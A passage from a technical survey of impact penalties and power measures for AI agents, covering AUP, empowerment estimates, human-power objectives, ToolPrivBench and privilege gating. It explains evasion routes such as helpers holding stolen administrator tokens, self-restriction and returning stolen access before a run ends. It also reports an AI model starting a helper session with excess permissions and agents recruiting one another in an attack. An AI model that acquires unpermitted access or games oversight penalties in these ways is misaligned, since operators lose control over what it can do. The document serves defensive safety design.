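A penalty on lost options is harder to avoid by building a helper. In Armstrong's grid example, the robot must stay able to reach the red button, and the helper has no legs unless the robot gives up its own. A robot without legs can't reach the button, so V falls to 0 and the robot is penalized. Sending the helper to press the button doesn't solve this, because the button gives its reward only once and V is 0 afterwards. The robot can avoid the penalty by building a helper that still obeys it, because it keeps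 the option as long as it can order the helper to the red button.

The general argument compares V with V₂, the most that the robot and helper could attain if both pursued the auxiliary goal. V₂ is at least as large as V, because the pair could follow the plan that gives V.

- A penalty on losses is max(baseline − V, 0). If it is zero, V is at least the baseline value, and so is V₂. The pair has lost nothing.
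- A penalty on gains is max(V − baseline, 0). If it is zero, V is at most the baseline value, but V₂ can be much larger. When the helper is beside the red button, V is 0.43 and V₂ is 0.9.

AUP penalizes both increases and decreases in V, so the robot has to keep V constant while the pair grows stronger. Armstrong thinks a capable agent could do this. He compares it to a person whose cash is being measured and who spends the cash but keeps a bank card.

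He also compared AUP and RR with his own earlier proposal, twenty billion questions, which penalizes changes to a very long list of facts about the world. Naiff and Goel give the air pressure in Dhaka as an example. The table shows whether each penalty still works once the agent has a helper.

| Penalty | Inaction baseline | Stepwise baseline, no rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| AUP | Mostly neutralised | Neutralised |
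| RR | Still works | Neutralised |
| Twenty billion questions | Still works | Neutralised |

RR's result gives little reassurance to someone worried about stolen tokens, because only a limit on gains would discourage the theft, and a helper removes that limit.

### The replies

Krakovna replied in the discussion under *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* that a stepwise baseline without rollouts misses every delayed effect, whether or not a helper is involved. With rollouts, creating the helper incurs a penalty if the helper achieves an auxiliary goal while the robot waits, and if that goal gives reward no matter who achieves it. A designer could choose goals that any active helper would achieve, such as reaching any state other than the one before the helper existed.

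Armstrong objected that this requires a general way to identify a second agent, which he suspects is impossible. Krakovna replied that the designer only has to recognise the starting state. Armstrong also objected that the penalty for creating a helper has to exceed the penalty for doing the job safely without one. Since later penalties vanish and a clever helper can finely adjust the auxiliary values, building it might be the useful action with the lowest penalty. Krakovna agreed that this comparison matters but maintained that the penalty would reflect whatever the helper did in the rollout.

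They agreed that rollouts in effect apply an inaction baseline from the moment the helper exists. The teleporter grid shows that this baseline restricts what the helper does but not what it becomes able to do. Krakovna's reply therefore works against a helper that uses a stolen token to achieve an auxiliary goal, but not against one that only holds the token.

In *(In)action rollouts*, Armstrong argued that the helper could escape even this restriction if the agent signalled that it was not following the hypothetical plan used in the calculation. A commenter doubted that the helper could do anything while keeping every goal's value at the baseline for every rollout length. Armstrong agreed that he should redo the argument with examples. In his illustrated post, he accepted that the helper is never completely free when the rollout consists of no-ops, because the agent's real behaviour then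 matches the hypothetical one.

In a comment on Armstrong's teleporter example, Turner called the gap between an agent's measured power and its actual power the main open challenge in the field. He hoped the own-goal penalty would close this gap, because an agent that limits its ability to do its task also makes itself worse at the task. Armstrong also described a way around this penalty, though Turner notes that Ofer, another critic, pointed it out first. The agent programs the helper to hold it back for one turn if it finishes building on time, but not if it finishes one turn late. Continuing to build and pausing for a turn then have the same value, so the penalty for building is zero.

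Turner concluded that the remaining weakness lay in how the formula measures inaction. He expected someone to fix it, since earlier objections to AUP had turned out to concern design choices that researchers could change. But he admitted that the weakness remained after all his other improvements, which was some evidence that it was harder to fix.

### Self-restriction

Armstrong answered that the fault is more general. The penalty depends on what the agent could do later, so the agent can lower it without a helper by restricting its own later actions. *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline* (2020) describes a robot that can reach the blue button in 8 moves by passing near the red one, or in 46 moves by a detour. The robot doesn't need to go south. If it can first block itself from moving south for a few turns, it incurs one penalty for doing so and then takes the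 short route with no further penalty.

The same trick works with the starting-state and inaction baselines, which counts against Turner's hope that a better measure of inaction would be enough. Armstrong's *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* (2020) attributes the problem to the search for the agent's best plan, which both RR and AUP require. Without that search, the penalty is an ordinary reward function and the agent gains nothing by restricting itself. Turner agreed that this was a key problem but noted that such restrictions are sometimes welcome, as when an agent gains a narrow ability instead of a general one.

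Later work has given AUP a smaller role. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, ranks five objectives by weight: deferring to people, keeping the off-switch usable, telling the truth, having little impact, and doing the task. For a single step, the low-impact penalty is

(1/k) × Σᵢ |expected uᵢ before the action − expected uᵢ after it|,

where each of the k auxiliary functions uᵢ scores the state of the world from 0 to 1, and the expectations come from the agent's beliefs. This formula doesn't search for a best plan, so it avoids the fault that Armstrong identified. But it registers a gain in power only if one of the functions describes that power, for example by scoring whether the agent's programs can change a company server.

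Nayebi also claims a guarantee for agents that create other agents. The guarantee limits the probability of a safety violation if the agent has learned its objectives accurately and plans almost optimally. The paper requires the created agents to respect shutdown commands, but a helper could do that while holding a stolen token.

### Delegated work

Coding agents routinely delegate work by running tests in the background, scheduling overnight backups and handing parts of a job to other sessions. These are setup actions when they stay within the permitted scope, but they can hide a gain in access even if the agent isn't trying to deceive anyone.

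If an administrator is about to delete the token file on the ten-outcome machine and the agent copies the token itself, the AUP penalty is 0.67. If the agent instead starts a helper that copies the token immediately and takes no orders, the penalty is 0. Each auxiliary goal rewards only what the agent brings about, so all ten values are the same as after a no-op. If the helper does take orders, the agent can have a server changed with its next command, and the penalty is 0.67 again. OpenAI's model, which started a helper session with wider permissions than the job needed, could have received either kind of score, depending on whether it could direct the session.

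One check is to calculate the one-step count for the agent together with everything it has started, including background processes, scheduled jobs and new accounts. A test runner with the agent's own rights adds nothing to this count, while a helper with the token adds 0.4, as much as the token would add if the agent held it. This check is better than penalizing all delegation, which would suppress ordinary work.

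Armstrong would also prefer to limit the combined power of the agent and its helpers, but he doubts that anyone can specify in general what counts as a helper. Identifying helpers is easier on a computer, where a designer can log many of the processes and accounts an agent creates. The measure of combined power should leave out other people's access, because otherwise a colleague's new permissions would raise the agent's penalty and give the agent a reason to block them.

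The designer also needs a rule for agents that restrict their own access. Suppose the agent takes the token and then adds a firewall rule that blocks its own access to three of the four servers. Its gain in the one-step count drops from 0.4 to 0.1. If the agent can remove the firewall rule, the designer should still count all four servers. If it can't, its access is narrower but still includes one server outside the permitted scope.

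### Totals for the whole run

A helper can gain access while the agent waits, so the designer has to look at more than the agent's own steps. In this example, the agent installs the library, starts a helper that can use it, and then does nothing.

| Step | Event | Agent alone | Agent and helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Start | 4/10 | 4/10 |
| 1 | Agent installs the library | 6/10 | 6/10 |
| 2 | Agent starts the helper | 6/10 | 6/10 |
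| 3 | Helper copies the token | 6/10 | 10/10 |
| 4 | Helper changes a server | 6/10 | 10/10 |
| 5 | Helper deletes its copy of the token | 6/10 | 6/10 |

If the designer measures only the agent, this run looks the same as one with only a permitted install. Adding the helper to the measurement isn't enough if the designer keeps the stepwise baseline, because the agent takes a no-op at steps 3 to 5 and the comparison gives 0 each time. The designer should instead compare each combined count with the count from a run in which the agent never acted, which stays at 4/10. The gain is then 0.6 at steps 3 and 4.

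Comparing only the final state with the baseline would miss the theft, since the gain at the end is 0.2, the same as for the install. Some penalties that apply at every step have this flaw too. Naiff and Goel describe one that charges for the change in the distance d from the baseline. If d starts at 0, the penalties over a run of T steps add up to

(γd₁ − d₀) + γ(γd₂ − d₁) + … + γᵀ⁻¹(γd_T − d_{T−1}) = γᵀd_T.

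The intermediate values cancel, so an agent that gives back what it took before the run ends receives no net penalty. The designer should record both the highest and final combined counts, and use the step-by-step figures to find when access was transferred.

Even the combined count would have missed much of the help that agents gave one another in the July attack on Hugging Face, because they recruited help through messages in the package repository rather than by starting one another. The list of helpers should therefore include any process that acts on the agent's messages. The count also needs a time limit, such as an hour, because hundreds of agents with identical rights can bring about far more outcomes in that time than one agent can.

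## Estimating options for agents that work in a shell

The ten-outcome machine was small enough for a designer to list everything the agent could do. Real coding agents work through a shell, a program that runs typed commands, and they can reach far too many states to list. A thousand files that can each be present or absent give 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations. So the designer has to estimate the agent's options by choosing a sample of goals and finding out how well the agent could achieve each one after an action and after a no-op.

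Naiff and Goel note that any measure of impact also needs a model that predicts what an action will change. Predicting this is easier for a container than for a factory, because a team can copy the container, run the action in one copy and see what happens.

### Doing nothing in a shell

In a gridworld, the no-op takes one step, like every other move, but shell commands take different lengths of time. Naiff and Goel suggest that an agent could do nothing by producing an empty string. A shell processes an empty line at once, whereas an install may take a minute, during which a token may expire or a colleague may change a file. If the designer compares the container after the install with one after an empty line, the penalty counts those changes against the agent. A better no-op is a command that waits exactly as long as the action takes.

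Waiting also differs from pausing or stopping if the agent has already started other programs. A test suite in the background keeps running while the agent waits, freezes if the team pauses the container, and may end if the team closes the agent's session. Waiting is the right comparison for a single command because the background programs run in both versions. To get a total for the whole run, the team needs a copy made before the agent's first command.

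### AUP in SafeLife

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) moved AUP from grids with dozens of states to SafeLife, a game with billions of states. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. The agent moves through the grid, creates or destroys cells next to it, and earns reward for tasks such as building grey patterns in marked areas. The grid also contains fragile green patterns, which the reward ignores. The side-effect score compares where the green cells are at the end of an episode with where they would have been without the agent.

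An agent in SafeLife would need far too much experience to learn how to pursue the random goals of the earlier grids, so Turner and colleagues used a single auxiliary goal that a neural network produced:

1. The agent acts at random for 100,000 steps and collects pictures of the game.
2. An autoencoder, a network that compresses data and then reconstructs it, learns to reduce each picture to one number. This number becomes the auxiliary reward.
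3. Over the next million steps, another network learns action values for that reward.
4. For the last 3.9 million steps, the agent trains on the task reward minus λ × |Q(s, a) − Q(s, no-op)|, where Q comes from the network in step 3. The weight λ rises gradually from 0.001 to 0.1, so that the agent learns the task before the penalty becomes large.

The table compares this agent with one that learned by the same algorithm without a penalty.

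| Task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | Higher | 28% of the unpenalized agent's |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 111% of the unpenalized agent's | 39% |
| Build patterns, many green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |

Turner and colleagues chose their settings using only the first task, so the result on the second is good evidence that the method can carry over. But the agents were trained and tested on the same levels, and results varied between sets of levels. In a separate series of runs on the first task, side effects tended to increase with the number of training levels, although the AUP agent always caused fewer than the unpenalized agent.

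A cruder penalty on any difference from the starting grid caused fewer side effects than AUP on the last two tasks in the table. But when new cells appeared at random, it usually earned no reward, because the grid changed regardless of what the agent did.

Some results surprised Turner and colleagues. Four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than one, although more goals had helped in the small grids. Compressing each picture to more than one number also tended to increase side effects, apparently because the agent learned the resulting goals badly. At a final weight of 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and at higher weights it stopped moving.

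A NeurIPS reviewer of *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) doubted that realistic environments would have a clear no-op or allow a long period of random exploration. Both doubts apply to a shell. An agent that types random characters gets mostly error messages, and one that runs random valid commands may delete its own files. A single number summarising a whole container is also unlikely to change when one small file appears, even if the file holds an administrator's token. Turner and colleagues warn that the auxiliary values may not reflect an agent's effects on distant parts of the world, which for a coding agent would include the company's servers.

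A proof in their paper gives a more basic reason to expect a low penalty for a stolen token. If the agent can get from either of two states to the other in at most k steps, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, no goal's value can differ between those states by more than

(1 − γᵏ) ÷ (1 − γ).

Copying a token takes one command, and so does deleting the copy. If nothing else on the machine changes, k is 1 and the limit is 1. With SafeLife's discount factor of 0.97, a goal can be worth up to 1 ÷ 0.03, or about 33. The change AUP measures for the theft is therefore at most about 3% of that range, whichever auxiliary goals the designer chooses. Turner and colleagues consider the light penalty on reversible actions a strength, since it lets the agent move a crate and put it back.

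SafeLife's score measures damage to green cells, so the study doesn't show whether a learned auxiliary goal can detect a harmful gain in options. Later work has focused on other parts of the method. In 2022, Turner and colleagues evaluated AUP by how well an agent could still serve an objective it learned only after a delay. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* compares estimated action values with those of a one-step no-op. In May 2026, Overman and Bayati kept the form of AUP's penalty but replaced the option values with evaluators' scores.

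### Empowerment estimates for language-model agents

Empowerment needs no list of goals, which makes it attractive for a shell. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, estimate it from records of what agents read and did. Their measure, effective empowerment, is the average of

log₂ [ P(future state | present state, action) ÷ P(future state | present state) ]

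over the actions the agent takes and the states it later reaches. If an action makes a later state eight times as likely as it would be on average from the same starting point, that state contributes 3 bits.

Counting how often each state occurs doesn't work with text, because "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" would count as different states. Song and colleagues therefore turn each text into a short list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They train networks to score how well a later text fits the present one, with and without the agent's action. The difference between the two scores is the estimate of empowerment. In two text-based games where they could also calculate empowerment directly, the estimated and calculated values had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94, where 1 means an identical order.

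They then tested whether the estimate reflects gaining access. On a simulated shop's administration site, they switched off automatic login, so the agent had to find a username and password on another page and enter them. GPT-4o with a memory of one previous step logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. Typing valid credentials scored 0.268 bits on average, and typing invalid ones scored −0.094. The negative score comes from the approximation, since real empowerment can't be negative. The difference was clear for passwords but not statistically significant for usernames, which had only 22 invalid entries.

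Song and colleagues present this as a way to detect agents that gain more access than intended. In their experiment, the login that registered as high empowerment was a setup action, because the task required it and the agent's standard prompt gave the address of the page with the credentials. The experiment included no unpermitted login for comparison and no package installs. It supports using the measure to find moments when access changes, but someone still has to check whether the access was allowed.

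In tasks on a copy of the discussion site Reddit, Qwen2.5-32B went to outside websites in 43 of 106 attempts, often the real Reddit. It did poorly on the tasks, yet its estimated empowerment was about as high as that of two better-performing models. Song and colleagues attribute this to the variety of outside pages and call the estimate artificially inflated. For someone worried about agents leaving their permitted scope, the higher estimate is partly correct, since an agent that can use the open internet has more options than one that can't.

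The measure can also rise when an agent gains nothing. In a simulated retail service, where every model failed more than 90% of the tasks, smaller models invented invalid tool calls and got many different error messages back. The estimate counted these messages as control over the environment because they depended on what the models had typed, so the smaller models scored higher. A shell also produces specific error messages, so a confused agent could look powerful there.

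The formula is also weak as a penalty because it misses actions that an agent always takes in a given state. Knowing such an action adds no information, so the two probabilities are equal and the score is log₂ 1 = 0. An agent that sometimes copies a token could score high for doing so, but it would score 0 at that step once it had learned to copy the token every time. A high score also doesn't mean that options have increased, since deleting a dataset can determine the future as strongly as logging in does.

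### A before-and-after test

A more direct approach is to let the agent attempt the auxiliary goals. For a matched pair in which both actions start from the same state, a team could proceed as follows:

1. Stop the agent just before the action and make three copies of the container, with stand-ins for the company's servers.
2. Wait in the first copy, perform the setup action in the second and the power acquisition in the third, taking the same time in each.
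3. Start a new session of the same model in each copy and give it an auxiliary task, with the same limit on commands.
4. Check automatically whether it succeeded, then discard the copy and restore a new one for the next run.
5. Compare the success rates over the same sample of tasks.

Restoring the copies after each run prevents changes to a server from helping or hindering the next run. The stand-ins are needed because copying a container doesn't copy the servers outside it, and hundreds of runs with a real administrator's token would be dangerous.

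A new session doesn't include the previous session's context, so the model may overlook the token or refuse to use it without an explanation. In either case, the success rate may not rise even though the token works. The team should therefore describe to the model what each session's copy contains and allow it to use everything there.

The team must also decide whether the original token file and the package mirror stay available during the auxiliary tasks. If they stay, the test measures the action's advantage over what the model would have found for itself. If the team removes them from all three copies, leaving only what the action obtained, the test measures what the agent now holds, as the one-step count does.

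No published run of this test is known. Song and colleagues' login experiment compares valid with invalid attempts, which tests whether the estimate responds to access, but it does not make the comparison within a matched pair.

### The cost of the test

Each run either succeeds or fails. With n independent runs and a success rate near 50%, the standard error of the measured rate, its typical chance variation, is √(0.25/n). For a difference between two copies, the variances add up:

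standard error of the difference = √(0.25/n + 0.25/n) = √(0.5/n).

The team needs 800 runs per copy to resolve a difference of 5 percentage points at two standard errors, found by solving 2 × √(0.5/n) = 0.05 for n. One pair with three copies needs 2,400 runs, and seven such pairs need 16,800. If each run lasts ten minutes, that is 2,800 hours of agent time, though many runs can go in parallel.

With 800 runs per copy, a test would still miss a true difference of 5 points about half the time, because chance would make the measured difference smaller than the true one and leave it short of two standard errors. About 1,600 runs per copy would raise the probability of detection to 80%. Detecting a difference half as large would take four times as many runs.

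Fewer runs are needed if most tasks are clearly easy or hard for the model. If the team repeats a fixed list of tasks equally often on every copy, and the model succeeds at each task either 10% or 90% of the time, 288 runs per copy are enough to meet the original standard. But that result would apply only to the tasks on the list. For example, repeating 40 tasks 20 times each gives 800 runs but still samples only 40 tasks.

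An average over all tasks can hide a large gain on a few. If one task in 20 needs the company's servers, a token that raises success on those tasks from 0% to 100% raises the average by only 5 percentage points. About ten runs per copy on the server tasks alone would show the change. The team should therefore report results for each kind of task as well as the average, and choose the kinds before looking at the results.

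AUP's formula creates another difficulty because it adds up the absolute change for each goal, so chance differences in either direction count as positive. Suppose the team has 40 tasks with success rates near 50% and runs each task 20 times per copy. The standard error of the difference for one task is then √(0.5/20), or about 16 percentage points, and an action that changes nothing would show an average absolute change of about 13 points. The team can check for this by comparing two copies that both only waited.

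The test takes far too much compute to run after every command in training. Calculating the penalties for one attempt with 50 commands would need 50 comparisons of 1,600 runs each, or 80,000 runs. In practice, the test can be used to check an estimator that needs less compute, such as a network that predicts success on the auxiliary tasks. The network would have to give the right order on the matched pairs before anyone used it to train an agent.

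### Options the model can use

The test measures only what a particular model manages to do, so it can reveal gains that RR and AUP barely detect. AUP's penalty for the standing token was tiny because a perfect planner could always take the token one step later, but a real model may never notice the file.

Suppose the original token file stays available in every copy, and the model completes 90% of the server tasks once it has the token. If it finds the file in 30% of runs, its success rate without the theft is 0.3 × 0.9 = 27%, so the theft adds 63 points. A stronger model that finds the file in 95% of runs already succeeds 85.5% of the time, so the theft adds only 4.5 points. As models improve, this version of the test becomes as insensitive as AUP. Removing the original file from all the copies avoids the problem, because neither model could succeed without the copied token.

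Measured success also depends on how the team sets up the agent. In one of Song and colleagues' grids, removing the instruction to reason step by step lowered estimated empowerment from 0.19 to 0.01 bits, although the available moves were the same. In the login experiment, GPT-4o-mini failed on all 182 attempts, and GPT-4o without memory failed on all 20. A team that tested only those two agents would have concluded that the credentials were no use to them.

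The test should therefore use the same model, memory and tools as the deployed agent, and the team should repeat it when any of these changes. A stronger model may also need its own list of auxiliary tasks. If the old model already completes nearly all the tasks in every copy, the new one can show little gain on them, even if it could use the token for work that isn't on the list.

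## Adding whose options are at stake and what was permitted

Even an exact count of the agent's options can't distinguish between two tokens with identical rights, and it leaves out the options of the people who depend on the servers. A designer can add a measure of what those people can still do and a separate penalty for using access that nobody granted.

### Other people's options

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, point out that RR and AUP consider only the agent's own future abilities. They reward the agent instead for the state in which it leaves the world for others. When the agent finishes, its last reward is

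α₁ × own reward + γ × α₂ × average value of the final state to others.

The average covers goals that other people or agents might pursue afterwards, each weighted by its likelihood. The two "caring coefficients", α₁ and α₂, set the weight of the agent's own reward relative to everyone else's.

One version counts only losses. For each goal, it uses the lower of the starting and final states' values, so the agent gains nothing by leaving others better off than they were at the start. This version would not penalize an install that affects only the agent's own workspace, however much the install widened the agent's options.

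Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tested the idea in a grid where two agents each have to build a box in a locked factory, and there is only one key. In one experiment, the agents worked at the same time, and the second followed fixed rules.

| Weight on the second agent's reward | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | What the first agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | Leaves with the key |
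| 0.011 to 1 | −25 | −33 | Returns the key on its way out |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | Lets the other agent go first |

Returning the key leaves the first agent 1 worse off and the second 90 better off, so a weight just above 1/90 is enough to make returning it worthwhile. Keys and tokens both give access, but taking the only key immediately stops the other agent from working, while copying a token leaves the owner's copy in place. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can learn to share something scarce, but not that it would leave a copyable credential alone.

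Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also note that their reward can give an agent a reason never to finish, because the penalty for harming others comes only at the end. They leave open how a designer would obtain a realistic list of other people's goals and their probabilities.

Using empowerment avoids that list. In Du, Tiomkin and colleagues' *AvE* (2020), an assistant learns to increase a person's empowerment, so it can help without working out what the person wants. Because calculating empowerment takes a lot of computation, the assistant uses a substitute that takes less. The method worked with real users, though it could not outperform an assistant that already knew the person's goal.

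Helping one person in this way can reduce what somebody else can do. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, placed a user, a bystander and an assistant in small grids with boxes that block the way. They trained the assistant to benefit only the user, then measured the bystander's empowerment, meaning how much the bystander's actions determined what happened three steps later. The table gives the share of 100 generated layouts in which the bystander had less empowerment with the trained assistant than with one that acted at random.

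| What the assistant can do | Trained to raise the user's empowerment | Trained to serve the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In the last row, the assistant trained on the inferred goal often froze the bystander when it tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that this assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference. The assistant trained on empowerment had less reason to freeze anyone, because it already assumed in its calculations that the bystander would wander.

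Using a random assistant as the baseline affects these rates. In one layout, the bystander starts behind a box in a corner, and the trained assistant never moves the box because the user has no use for the corner. A random assistant would sometimes move it, so leaving it there counts as disempowerment. It would not count if the baseline were an assistant that did nothing.

Yang and colleagues also trained the assistant on the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Of 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user earned less reward.

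The same conflict can arise when an agent uses an administrator's token without permission to get one team's build working. The team gains, but the servers' owner loses control over who can change them. A measure that covers only the user would therefore favour using the token. It also has to cover the owner, who may never have dealt with the agent.

### A measure of human power

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose giving an AI system the objective of increasing and balancing the power of everyone it affects. Each possible goal is an event that a person might want, and the system estimates the probability that the person could bring it about. With the exponent they suggest, one person's power is

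log₂ of the sum, over all goals, of (probability of reaching the goal)².

A person who can choose between four certain outcomes has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of power. If the person could reach each outcome only half the time, the sum of the squared probabilities would be 4 × 0.5² = 1, and the power would be log₂ 1 = 0 bits. Squaring the probabilities gives the system a reason to make people's options reliable as well as numerous.

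The system's reward depends on how power is distributed among people as well as on how much they have in total. In the simplest case, it divides 1 by the sum inside the logarithm for each person and adds up the results. The larger the total, the less reward it earns. Two server owners with four options each that they are certain to achieve give 1/4 + 1/4 = 0.5. If the system's actions left one owner with seven such options and the other with one, the total would be 1/7 + 1 = 1.14, so the system would earn much less reward even though there are still eight options.

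Both the size and the direction of these changes depend on what the system is expected to do next. Heitzig and Potham model people as preparing for the worst action the system hasn't committed to avoiding. This rewards the system for making commitments, since people can do more when they have less to guard against. But they calculate people's power from what the system would actually do.

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) drop the worst-case step and take the model of human behaviour as given. They still calculate power from the system's actual behaviour, and they leave large-scale estimation and empirical tests to a companion paper.

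An awkward consequence of using actual behaviour is that stealing a token takes nothing from the owner's power if the agent would never use the token against the owner. If the agent would use it to repair the servers, the owner's power might even rise. Heitzig and Potham expect their objective to give the system, among other incentives, a reason to protect itself from disempowerment, which could include keeping access it finds useful. An objective like this can favour power acquisition by a well-meaning agent.

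### The owner's four aims

The ten-outcome machine shows how much the assumption about later behaviour matters. Suppose the owner of the four company servers has one aim for each, to keep it running as it is. Anyone with the administrator's token can defeat all four aims before the owner can react. Let K be the number of aims the owner can still achieve. The charge for an action is

max( K after a no-op − K after the action, 0 ) ÷ 4.

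| What the agent is assumed to do afterwards | K after a no-op | K after the install | K after copying the token | Charge for the install | Charge for the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Its worst, with the access it now holds | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Its worst, including acquiring more access | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the agent stays idle after copying the token, the owner loses nothing, because all the servers keep running. If the agent may use what it holds to do as much harm as possible, it can defeat every one of the owner's aims with the token but none with the library, which is the result the designer wants. If the agent may also acquire more access, it could still take the token after a no-op. Copying the token now therefore adds no further threat to the owner's aims, and the charge is 0 again, much as AUP gave a tiny penalty for an opportunity that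 stays open. The charge would return to 1 only if the file were about to disappear.

The designer should therefore assume the worst use of current access and rule out further acquisition. This makes the weight much easier to set than for AUP. When the token is the only route to a reward of 1, any weight above 1 deters the theft, and even a long series of harmless installs adds nothing to the penalty. The designer still has to list the owner's aims, so the counting problem returns for actions that threaten only some of them.

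However, the calculation does not separate theft from authorised work. The instructions for the certificate job might tell the agent to collect an administrator's token from a particular store. With that token, the agent could defeat all four aims, so the charge is 1, the same as for theft. No weight on the charge can therefore deter the theft without also deterring an authorised job worth the same reward.

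Handing over the token before the run begins would avoid the charge, because K would then be 0 whatever the agent did next. But shutting down a server would also incur no charge, because the aim already counts as lost. A designer could catch the shutdown by computing the charge for an idle agent too. If the owner can't restart the server, K falls from 4 to 3 and the charge is 0.25. The designer can't learn from either calculation whether the owner agreed to hand over the token.

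### Least privilege and the choice of tools

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes least privilege, a long-standing principle in computer security, as using resources only with the privileges necessary to complete the job. Organisations rarely achieve this. In one vendor's analysis of cloud systems, which the paper cites, accounts used only 1% of their permissions.

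Least privilege, like Ji and colleagues' definition of escalation, depends on what the task needs. An agent can therefore violate least privilege without leaving its scope, by picking an administrator's tool it is allowed to use when a narrower one would be enough.

In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) measured how often language-model agents make that choice. Their benchmark, ToolPrivBench, has 544 simulated scenarios in eight areas, including databases, coding and healthcare. In each scenario, the agent gets a task and six tools, three with lower privileges and three with higher. In one, a user wants a rate limit raised on a test system, and the agent can raise it with the test system's own tools or an administrator's override.

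Any of the six tools can do the job alone. Two language models checked this for every scenario, and human reviewers then removed the doubtful cases. The need to finish the job therefore doesn't justify an agent's choice of a higher-privilege tool.

Each lower-privilege tool returns a temporary error, such as a lost connection, the first time the agent calls it, and works the second time. The higher-privilege tools work on the first call. An agent fails the scenario if, within five turns, it uses a higher-privilege tool before trying all three lower-privilege ones.

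Six of the eleven models failed more than 30% of the scenarios. The failure rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B and 55.9% for LLaMA-3.1-8B, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Errors made a large difference. GPT-5.2 chose a higher-privilege tool immediately in only 5 scenarios, but did so in 13 more after trying one lower-privilege tool and in another 35 after trying two.

These failures are not power acquisition, because the agents had permission to use every tool. But they show that a routine error can push an agent towards broader access than it needs. An agent would be in a similar position if its package install failed because of a lost connection and it could see an administrator's token, but ToolPrivBench doesn't test whether it would use the token without permission.

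### Prompting and training for lower privileges

Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not reliably help. Yang, Bu and colleagues applied an existing method of this kind to two small models. On a separate test of harmful behaviour, the score fell from 67.4% to 10.5% for Ministral-8B and from 41.9% to 6.7% for Qwen2.5-7B. But on ToolPrivBench, Ministral's failure rate fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%, and Qwen's rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. The rate-limit request contains nothing harmful for a model trained this way to refuse.

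They also added prompt instructions telling agents to prefer the least privileged tool, avoid elevated permissions unless necessary, and retry at the same level before going higher. This lowered the failure rate, but less so after the lower-privilege tools had returned errors.

Training aimed at the choice itself worked better. The team first had the models imitate 1,994 example runs that reasoned about privileges, then used GRPO on new scenarios. Apart from small adjustments for length and efficiency, a run earned

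- 1 for finishing the task with lower-privilege tools only;
- 0.3 for trying every lower-privilege tool first, but not finishing the task with them;
- −1 for using a higher-privilege tool sooner;
- 0.1 for anything else.

Qwen3-8B's failure rate fell from 64.9% to 27.0%. Of two smaller models, the one that reasons before answering ended at 18.9% and the other at 39.7%. Scores on general knowledge and mathematics hardly changed, but one of the smaller models lost about three points on a test of choosing tools.

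The designers labelled every tool in advance, so this reward doesn't require an estimate of how many outcomes a tool makes possible. In both the training scenarios and the test, a lower-privilege tool failed once and then worked, so the models may have learned to retry after an error more than to weigh privileges in general. The results don't show how the models would behave with a credential that nobody had listed as a tool.

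The 0.3 reward would also be wrong for a stolen token. It lets an agent turn to a higher-privilege tool after everything else has failed, which is reasonable if the agent has permission to use that tool. Without permission, the same reward encourages theft as a last resort. A designer would have to make the reward negative for anything outside the agent's permitted scope, even when no permitted tool works.

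### Authorisation as a gate

Permission can also determine which tools the agent sees. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, label each tool as low, medium or high risk and list the facts that authorise its use. A program outside the model shows the agent a medium- or high-risk tool only if the tool is on a shortest route to the goal and all those facts hold. For example, an agent asked to summarise an email never sees the tool for sending one.

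To choose a route, the program adds up

number of steps + λ × total risk,

where a low-risk step adds no risk, a medium-risk step adds 1 and a high-risk step adds 4. At their usual weight of 2, a route consisting of one high-risk step costs 1 + 2 × 4 = 9, so the program prefers any low-risk route of up to eight steps. The weight affects only the choice between routes. No weight, however low, makes an unauthorised tool available.

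In Iyer and Babu's benchmark, the gate eliminated unauthorised exposure to risky tools and stopped planted instructions from triggering the targeted high-risk calls. Agents could still complete tasks that required authorisation. The same pattern appeared with seven commercially hosted models. But the defence failed when the planted text could forge the authorising facts.

Authorisation therefore has to come from a trusted source, such as the user's confirmation or a check the system performs itself. The words "anyone may use this token" in the token file would not count. The gate also doesn't stop an agent that was legitimately given administrator access for the certificate job from using it for something else.

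### Privilege budgets

Parkinson and colleagues propose a budget that the agent draws down for as long as it holds extra permissions. The agent starts with a small set of permissions and can request more, up to a limit set by its owner. Each grant is a lease that expires. The budget refills over time, but when it runs out, the program that issues credentials withdraws every permission beyond the starting set.

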